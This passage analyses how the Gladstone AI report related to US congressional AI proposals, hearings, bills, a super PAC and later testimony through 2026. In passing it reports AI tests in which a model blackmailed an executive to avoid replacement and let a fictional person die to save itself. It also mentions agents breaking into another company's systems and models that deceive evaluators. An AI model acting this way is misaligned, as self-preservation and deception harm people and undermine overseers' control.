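The senators already had plenty of material on weapons. They cited work from the RAND Corporation, Carnegie Mellon and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific on how language models might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They conceded that a determined person could already find much of this information online, but worried that a model could collect it in one place and explain it to someone without training. Other senators' staff could look up these sources but couldn't check what unnamed lab employees had told Gladstone.

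Some of the letter's evidence was weaker than the letter made it look. The senators cited RAND's early findings in a note last checked in December 2023. In the full results, which RAND published in January 2024, teams planning a mock biological attack did no measurably better with a language model than with the internet alone.

Romney's interest in the subject also predates the Gladstone report. In September 2023 he was the senior Republican on a Senate subcommittee that heard testimony about extreme risks from advanced AI, including a warning that the government might lack the legal authority to deal with them. The letter cites that hearing. Very probably at the same hearing, the chair, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, said she was working on a framework for AI that criminals couldn't easily abuse and that "cannot easily behave in unexpected ways" harmful to the public. According to the Senate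 Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee record, she wanted Congress to look at eventually restricting all AI hardware to running "fundamentally safe systems". Hassan had therefore raised both of the Gladstone report's main dangers six months before it came out, along with the idea of a hardware rule at least as sweeping as anything in its action plan.

### How the senators' plan differed from Gladstone's

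The senators' framework would require companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI to vet their customers and report big purchases. A developer would have to notify an overseer before training a covered model, build in safeguards against the four weapons risks, and meet cybersecurity standards to protect the model from theft and leaks. The developer would also need a license before releasing the model.

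| | Gladstone's action plan | The senators' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weaponization and loss of control | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons |
| Models | From 10^23 operations in the example tiers | Above 10^26 operations, if general-purpose or meant for certain sensitive fields |
| Before training | Permission | Notice |
| Before release | Permission | A license, after an evaluation |
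| Largest training runs | Illegal, from 10^25 operations in the example | Legal |
| Publishing model weights | Possible ban for powerful models | Legal with a license, for low-risk models |
| Regulator | A new agency | A new agency or one of three alternatives |
| Liability and emergency powers | Yes | No |

The senators took their threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110 and wanted the overseer to review it regularly. Their rules would not have covered GPT-4, which was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Gladstone's example rules would have banned the training of every model that the senators planned to license.

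The senators' plan had no ceiling, which matters more than the gap between the thresholds because Harris and colleagues expected regulators to set their own numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz had come close to predicting the senators' choice of threshold when he wrote in *On the Gladstone Report* that rules to protect a model's weights would probably have to start at 10^26 in practice.

The plans also differ greatly on loss of control. The senators would have limited the evaluation before release to safeguards against the four weapons risks. A model that deceived its developers could have passed if it reliably refused to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The overseer would also have reported to Congress on new risks, so rules on loss of control might have followed later, but the senators didn't ask for them in April 2024.

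The plans differ less on who should regulate than they seem to. The senators offered four options: a new agency, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a committee drawn from several agencies. Harris and colleagues asked for a new agency but described their recommendations as "semi-flexible", and said existing offices could take over some of the functions they had assigned to new ones.

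The senators' plan and the Gladstone report both include a license before release, a compute threshold, vetting of hardware customers and protection against theft. The executive order already had the threshold and reporting duties for owners of large computing clusters, and the Hawley-Blumenthal framework already had the license. The senators could have assembled their plan from those two documents alone. Their plan resembles the Gladstone report, but the evidence on timing makes it unlikely that the report shaped it.

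### The Senate roadmap

The Senate AI Working Group, Schumer and his three colleagues, published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. The members wrote that they wanted to minimize AI's risks "in the near and long term", but most of their concrete goals concerned research. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* reported that they sought at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation and made few calls for explicit guardrails. They mostly asked committees to work out how existing rules applied to AI and to write any new ones.

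Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* found just one mention of existential risk in the roadmap and its accompanying material. That mention was a remark that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" that AI systems might cause severe harm, while others were more optimistic.

The working group was more interested in advanced AI than a count of its mentions of existential risk suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) quotes passages in which the senators acknowledged "the significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about general-purpose systems reaching AGI. The senators also asked committees to consider rules based on what models can do, and to look for proxy measures where tests fall short, of which training compute is the best known. This resembles Gladstone's reasoning for a compute threshold,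 but the senators stopped well short of choosing one.

The working group had its own source for such concerns in its closed forums. One, held on 6 December 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The roadmap was meant to sum up these forums, all held before Gladstone delivered its report. No evidence has turned up that the report contributed to the roadmap.

The Institute, which had promoted the Gladstone report on launch day, worried that leaving the details to committees would delay legislation until it was too late. Its own recommendations were much closer to the action plan, including a central federal authority, licenses, security features on chips and strict liability for the most advanced systems. But the Institute proposed requiring a license to distribute a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, whereas Gladstone's example would have outlawed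 training it.

The Institute also suggested requiring a license for any model that crossed one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 operations or 100 billion weights. This would make it harder for a company to avoid licensing by training more efficiently. It would also cover some older models, such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights but was trained with about a thirtieth of the threshold compute.

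Romney told Roll Call that the government still had no restrictions on uses of AI that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences", and that he wanted some. He thought his plan was unlikely to pass that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was also worried, but his concern predated the Gladstone report. In 2023 he had signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He and his colleague Sara Jacobs had added a provision to the House's annual defense bill that required a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. On the harder question of how to stop AI from explaining how to make a better biological weapon, he said, "we're still gathering data and trying to explore."

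The nuclear provision suggests what was politically feasible at the time. It addressed an extreme danger without requiring anything of the companies building AI models. Licensing would have burdened them, and IBM was lobbying against it. As many as 100 IBM executives were about to visit Washington to talk to lawmakers about AI. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told reporters that courts should instead hold developers and users liable for harm. Gladstone wanted both licensing and liability, because compensation after the fact is of little use if the harm is catastrophic.

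### Hearings in May and June 2024

Members of Congress had further chances to cite the Gladstone report at two hearings held after the roadmap came out. On 22 May, the House Committee on Homeland Security met to discuss how the Department of Homeland Security could use AI. Mark Green, the Republican chairman, warned that attackers had begun testing AI-made malware that could help them hit pipelines and railways. His source was the department's own threat assessment, which Romney and his colleagues had also cited, although the Gladstone report also included attacks on infrastructure among its examples of weaponization.

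Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat, talked about bias, civil liberties and foreign interference in elections. Neither of them mentioned Gladstone in his opening statement. The contents of the published record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025), list only one outside document submitted by a member, an article from Wired.

A hearing on 4 June dealt more directly with the kinds of measures Gladstone proposed. The Joint Economic Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024) records that one witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on AI-specific agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes. The fourth line of effort in Gladstone's action plan consists largely of these measures.

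In his written testimony, Thierer (2024) argued that if "fear-based policies" held back American AI, "China wins." His moratorium would leave existing laws in force, including those on civil rights, consumer protection and national security, and agencies would check them for gaps. This is a reasonable way to deal with harms that resemble older ones, but a weaker answer to Gladstone, which argued for acting early because some AI accidents might be impossible to reverse.

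Thierer attached an article from 29 May in which he complained about "extreme AI proposals premised on far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots". The description could easily fit Gladstone, but he didn't name the firm in the article or in his spoken statement. When he mentioned critics who wanted to pause AI, he linked to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. He had more pressing targets than a consultant's report. He attacked a Colorado law and a California bill on frontier models, and he counted more than 700 federal and state proposals on AI, many with a real chance of becoming law.

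Another witness, the physician Brian Miller, said that going too far with regulation now would be like "putting airbags in cars in 1920". Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the roadmap's four authors, talked about finding where AI would bring benefits and where "we have to be careful". He addressed the same problem as Gladstone but drew on the working group's conversations.

### The task force report and the Romney bill

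The House task force led by Jay Obernolte and Lieu delivered its report in December 2024. It found limited evidence so far for restricting open models, a position close to the Biden administration's and far from Gladstone's. No trace of Gladstone has been found in the task force's work. The task force's report seems to have remained a reference for members longer than Gladstone's did. The House Science Committee (2026) cited the task force's report in the background paper for a January 2026 hearing.

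That same December, Romney and his three colleagues turned their framework into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Senator Maggie Hassan joined them as a sponsor. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, does not mention Gladstone and states that the bill came from the April framework.

The sponsors settled on an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. It would write a "take-home test" for developers to check their own models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The head of the office would then have 90 days to review a model's safeguards before release. The largest data centers would have to report their owners and locations, and companies renting out computing power would check the identity of foreign customers.

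The bill was milder than the framework in one important respect, its presumption of approval. Officials would need a reason to stop a model, whereas under an ordinary license the developer has to show that it meets the conditions. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, and Gladstone had warned that tests can't prove a model lacks a dangerous ability. In such a case, officials would usually approve the model under the bill, while a licensing agency of the kind Gladstone wanted could withhold approval.

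Moran said the sponsors had made changes after hearing from the technology industry, government and others. The senators had invited comments from anyone until 17 May, so Gladstone could have sent some. That is the most plausible way the firm might have influenced the bill, but no list of respondents has turned up. The changes also moved the bill away from Gladstone's position and toward what a company would prefer.

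The bill had almost no chance of passing because its sponsors introduced it in the last weeks of that Congress. It expired in January 2025, when Romney also left the Senate. He had described it as a starting point for Congress and "the incoming administration".

### Where Gladstone's name does appear

In 2025 Congress became more interested in whether China could steal American AI. A journalist and an advocacy group began to mention Gladstone in their coverage of Congress's work.

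On 7 May 2025 the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the theft of AI secrets. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said that China's rapid progress owed much to stolen intellectual property and efforts to evade export controls. Helen Toner of Georgetown University recommended more voluntary cooperation between AI companies and national security officials. The Washington Times (2025) ended its story with Gladstone's finding that China's Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. The reporter added this as background and didn't attribute it to anyone at the hearing.

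The finding very probably comes from the Harris brothers' 2025 study of security at data centers and labs, because it matches that study's subject and date. It rests on interviews with lab staff, intelligence officers and hackers, so "determined" is too strong a word. Experienced people may well be right to assume that spies have got into a company, but their opinion doesn't show what the spies took.

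Soon afterwards, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China, John Moolenaar (R-Michigan) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois), introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act with Darin LaHood (R-Illinois). The bill would require the National Security Agency to write an "AI security playbook" on weak points in American AI infrastructure and how to defend them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill. MacKenzie's announcement for the group, *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*, cited "recent research from Gladstone AI" to show that cheap sabotage could disable top labs for months and that attackers could steal their model weights. This is the closest connection found between Gladstone and a bill, but the sponsors didn't write the announcement, and "recent research" in mid-2025 most likely meant the brothers' newer study. The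 citation shows that people lobbying for the bill found the firm's work useful, but it doesn't show that the sponsors had relied on it.

The bill addresses one of the main worries in the 2024 report, the theft of powerful models from American developers. But Harris and colleagues had wanted binding safeguards, and a playbook would not force any lab to improve its security.

Members of the same committee also talked about AGI at a hearing that year. Krishnamoorthi said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Gladstone had also compared advanced AI to the arrival of nuclear weapons, but did so to argue for controls and a treaty. The Manhattan Project was a race to build the bomb first, so Nunn's comparison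 suits an argument for moving faster.

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, former officials said that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Many people in Washington were making this argument by then, so hearing it in Congress was no longer evidence that anyone had read Gladstone's report.

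### Later bills on losing control of AI

The Romney bill did not include loss of control, but other bills began to in 2025. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up an Energy Department program to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It lists loss of control and weaponization by adversaries among the risks to look for. Of these bills, it comes closest to Gladstone's description of the problem. But its sponsors had been working on AI licensing since 2023, and both terms were common among AI safety researchers by 2025, so the shared terms are weak evidence that the bill drew on the report.

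Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, which would fund research, and set up a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to detect and prevent AI systems that develop their own goals, preserve themselves or copy themselves. In its third line of effort, Gladstone also called for public funding for safety research.

The Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* gives unusual detail about its sources. It cites research in the journal Nature on models that deceive and cheat, and the 2023 call for a pause. According to the document, Sherman's office developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is the president of MIRI, where Edouard Harris once did some work, but that is a very weak connection to the 2024 report. Showing that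 Gladstone had influenced a bill would require a similar credit naming Gladstone.

Sherman also explained the danger differently, worrying that AI would become self-aware and have ambitions of its own. The Gladstone report's loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on self-awareness, only on skill at planning and a slightly wrong goal. A test for self-awareness could therefore miss the systems Gladstone had in mind. Sherman's list of behaviors to watch for, such as self-preservation, is more useful because researchers can look for them directly.

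The bill in Congress closest to Gladstone's training ban was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, two and a half years after the report. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

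Gladstone had also proposed a new federal body and a legal limit on development, but its limit was an amount of training compute. A ban based on traits targets the danger more directly and wouldn't become outdated as training gets more efficient. However, a developer may not find out which traits a model has until after training it. In its headline, Reason objected that the bill would make existing AI illegal. Gladstone's example thresholds had drawn the same objection because they covered GPT-4.

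No source links the Sanders bill to Gladstone, and its sponsors had plenty of other reasons to act. They wrote it after years of public campaigning against superintelligence and a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

Obernolte had meanwhile been working on a less drastic plan. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It appeared in the same week as a White House executive order on AI and OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Sam Altman was also meeting congressional leaders that week. These are more plausible outside influences on the draft than the Gladstone report, which dates from early 2024.

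Lieu, who had led the House task force with Obernolte, publicly opposed the draft on 4 June. He and two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, wrote in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They didn't say what they wanted added, so their statement doesn't show that they support licensing or a limit on training.

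## How did the authors take their case to Congress afterwards?

Mark Beall went into political advocacy on the day the report came out, and fifteen months later he testified before a House committee. Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote a second report for Gladstone AI, about protecting American AI from foreign spies and saboteurs, and promoted it in long podcast interviews.

### The super PAC

Beall was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024, but by 11 March he had left to run Americans for AI Safety. He told VentureBeat that it was, to his knowledge, the first super PAC for AI safety. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money to help or oppose candidates, but it can't give them money or coordinate with their campaigns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Beall's co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican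 consultant who had worked on school choice and with the early Tea Party movement.

The group told TIME that it wanted to make AI safety "a key issue in the 2024 elections" and get a law passed by the end of the year. It didn't disclose its funding but planned to raise "millions of dollars". Beall said it had secured some initial money and would run a national campaign to educate voters.

The group did not raise the millions it sought. It raised $15,750 in 2023 and 2024 and spent all of it, according to FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025), the Federal Election Commission's list of super PAC totals. If "millions" meant at least two million, that was less than 1% of its target. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, raised $260 million over the same two years.

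Americans for AI Safety also reported no independent expenditures, meaning money spent urging people to vote for or against a candidate. It could still have paid for some voter education, since an ad about AI that takes no side in a race doesn't count, but $15,750 buys very little of that in a national election. Beall's first backers may have pulled out or funded another organization. Congress passed no AI safety law in 2024.

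Other groups later raised much more money. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, had raised $80 million by June 2026, about five thousand times as much as Beall's group. Its organizers attributed the surge in donations to a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given it $20 million.

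Beall was right that people would pay for this kind of politics, but he was about two years early. It is unclear how much the money affects elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (July 2026) reported that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### The timing of the launch

VentureBeat's reporter thought it "strange" that the super PAC started on the same day as an apparently non-political report. Jeremie Harris had said that the State Department wanted Gladstone to be "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". Beall, one of the report's three authors, started campaigning for a law on the day it was published, which gave any skeptical congressional aide an easy reason to treat the report as campaign material. He added to that impression by praising Gladstone's "academic paper" and saying that "now, the real work begins." He had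 run the firm until sometime in the previous ten weeks, so he was probably planning the super PAC while he and the brothers were finishing the report.

There is a good case for the advocacy itself. A report written for one bureau of the State Department doesn't reach legislators unless somebody takes it to them, and researchers who want a law passed routinely take their work to legislators. Beall left Gladstone first and told reporters what he was doing. A super PAC also has to file its finances publicly, which is how we know this one raised so little.

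Jeremie Harris said that the super PAC was entirely independent of Gladstone and that Gladstone had no part in choosing the PAC's launch date. That may well be true, but Beall was a co-author and could easily have known when the report was coming out. Waiting a month would have lost him some publicity, but it would have let people judge the report as research first. The damage was probably small, because the PAC did so little afterwards and no member of Congress is known to have dismissed the report for this reason.

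### Beall's testimony in June 2025

On 25 June 2025 Beall, by then president of government affairs at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, testified before the House committee on competition with China (transcript in House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The other two witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank.

John Moolenaar, the chairman, introduced Beall as someone who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and "co-founded Gladstone AI to focus on frontier model security." Nobody, including Beall, mentioned the State Department report in the hundred minutes that followed. He may have cited it in his written statement, which is not in the transcript. Mentioning the report might not have helped him with a Republican-led committee, since it was commissioned under President Biden and called for a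 licensing agency.

Beall argued that the United States was in two races. The first was a familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he argued America should try to win. The second was the race toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it.

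Beall's program had three parts: protect, promote and prepare. To protect American technology, he wanted tighter control of chips, and cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips into China the year before. To promote it, he wanted to spread American AI at home and abroad, partly through "deregulation and acceleration". To prepare, he urged Congress to set up a classified program that would test AI systems for "loss of control risk and weaponization risk". The action plan uses the same names for its two main dangers, which connects Beall's proposal directly to it.

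| | Action plan, 2024 | Beall's spoken testimony, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses to train or release models | Yes | Not requested |
| Ban on the largest training runs | Yes | Not requested |
| Testing | A basis for licensing decisions | A classified government program |
| Open weights | Urgently consider a ban, possibly with jail terms | Congress should consider which capabilities are too dangerous to publish |
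| Chips | Export controls, possibly with monitoring built into chips | Chip tracking, and a block on Chinese access through cloud services |
| Agreements abroad | An international agency and safeguards in international law | A narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent |

A testing program is a much smaller request than a licensing regime. Officials would learn what a model can do but would gain no power to stop anyone from building or releasing it. Beall presented the program as a first step that would give Congress the data to make informed choices.

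Beall still supported some regulation. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked him about a moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was debating. Beall said thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but the public wanted safeguards, so ideally Congress would replace the states' rules with federal ones. He compared AI to nuclear power, where he thought lax oversight had potentially led to an accident and then to such heavy regulation that the country lost much of the benefit. He argued that adopting modest rules early could prevent a similar overreaction to AI.

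Beall's argument on open weights had changed more than his position. In 2024 Edouard Harris had defended restrictions on safety grounds. Beall told Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, that open publication undermined the chip controls, because Chinese developers could download an American model's weights and build on them with the chips they already had. That argument is sensible, and a committee on China was more likely to care about it.

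Beall's two races are harder to separate than he suggested. The same companies compete in both, using the same chips and often the same models, so a policy that speeds up the commercial race will probably speed up the dangerous one. His best answer was his reply to LaHood that a country's lead depends on relative speed. The United States could therefore keep its lead by slowing China down as well as by going faster itself. A long lead would in principle give American developers time to be careful, but it would not slow the race among American labs, which the action plan had raised as a concern.

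### How members responded

Sixteen members attended, and at least five brought up superintelligence or AI escaping human control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, did so before any witness had spoken. He played a clip from *The Matrix* about a rogue AI army and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. He said no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe".

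That is close to the principle behind a license. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, came closer to how licensing works when he asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI should require checks by an outside party. Clark thought it was too early for that, and that everyone should agree on the tests first. Nobody asked Beall whether he still favored licensing.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was worried about an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude, working as an assistant at a fictional firm, tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies look for such behavior and publish what they find. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". Krishnamoorthi asked about another Anthropic test, in which a model let a fictional person die to save itself. Both experiments gave members something concrete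 to ask about, though neither shows how a future AGI would behave.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, responded most directly to Beall. She said his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. She also asked whether a mistake by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she requested written answers.

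Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what red line China must not cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors, a line that would apply equally to an American company. Moran said he "absolutely" agreed, then said the United States had to win the race.

Other members drew the same conclusion. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", and took from this that America had to win. He then asked Clark and Mahnken whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Beall had described superintelligence as a danger to everyone, but Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, treated it as something to win. He said the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century, and called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

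Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, was more interested in limits and wanted something like a Geneva Convention for the most extreme uses of AI. Beall named three areas where the United States needed to know what it wanted: AI's effect on the nuclear and military balance, autonomous weapons, and superintelligence. Mahnken thought the world was still very far from any such agreement.

The committee was much more willing to discuss loss of control than the House members who had debated Biden's executive order in March 2024, but its members' concern rarely led them to support rules on American companies. No member took up the classified testing program that Beall had requested. Three months later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill with a testing program for the same two dangers. The program resembles Beall's proposal, though nothing found shows that they took it from him.

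### Who gets the credit?

By 2026 Beall was president of the AI Policy Institute, whose polls TIME had cited in its story on the Gladstone report. In a fundraising appeal that year, the institute said that at the start of 2025 hardly anyone on Capitol Hill was talking about superintelligence or the risk of losing control of AI. It counted more than thirty members of Congress who had since discussed these topics publicly without dismissing them, and claimed "substantial credit" for a good part of the change. It called Beall's testimony an inflection point and quoted the newsletter Transformer, which had written that lawmakers at the hearing showed an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago".

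The appeal asked for donations and named none of the thirty members. Even if the count is right, thirty members are about 6% of Congress. Transformer was praising the lawmakers, and Krishnamoorthi had written his opening remarks before he heard Beall speak. The group may have briefed him or others privately, which would be a better reason to credit it than the hearing, but the public transcript doesn't show whether it did. Anthropic's experiments may have mattered as much, since Clark described one in his opening statement and two members then questioned him about the company's tests.

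Beall eventually found the money he had wanted in 2024, though for research, polling and education instead of elections. The Institute planned to spend $3.87 million in 2026, nearly 250 times what the super PAC had raised, and was still raising part of that. Much of its recent funding came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on extreme risks.

The appeal also says that Beall "co-authored a landmark State Department report on AI-related risks". Its biography of him identifies Gladstone only as an AI startup. Several headline writers also credited the report to the department in 2024, but the mistake is harder to excuse in a biography written by Beall's own organization.

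### The Harris brothers turn to security

The brothers published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025, with some passages blacked out. It covers physical security, energy supplies, spying through the signals that equipment gives off, and the staff of AI companies. It also has a section on AI control, so the brothers were still worried about systems escaping their developers' control. Later headings concern a national project's objective, ownership and funding. No heading up to that point mentions a license or a limit on training.

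The change of subject is striking because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous training runs, and in 2024 the same authors had wanted Congress to outlaw the largest ones. But they could study how to secure such a project without favoring it, so their assumptions may have changed more than their beliefs. The brothers had already worried about the theft of model weights in 2024, when they treated security as one part of a system of regulation. They now gave it most of the space.

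Their interviews had a similar emphasis. The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, which runs for more than two hours, covers supply chains, China's strategy on open-source models and what would have to happen before the US and China could cooperate. Two weeks before Beall testified, the brothers appeared on Limitless' *U.S. vs China's Race to Superintelligence* (2025) to discuss energy, espionage and what it would mean to "win". The episode lasts about an hour and a half, but less than five minutes near the end are set aside for national security recommendations, so a congressional aide would have learned much more from it about the contest with China than about what Congress should pass.

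Prince William County in Virginia, which has many data centers, put a copy of the second report on its website, apparently as reading for an advisory group on data center rules. The brothers' chapters on physical security and power supplies were of more practical use to the county than anything in the action plan, because a county decides where companies may build data centers but can't license AI models or limit training runs.
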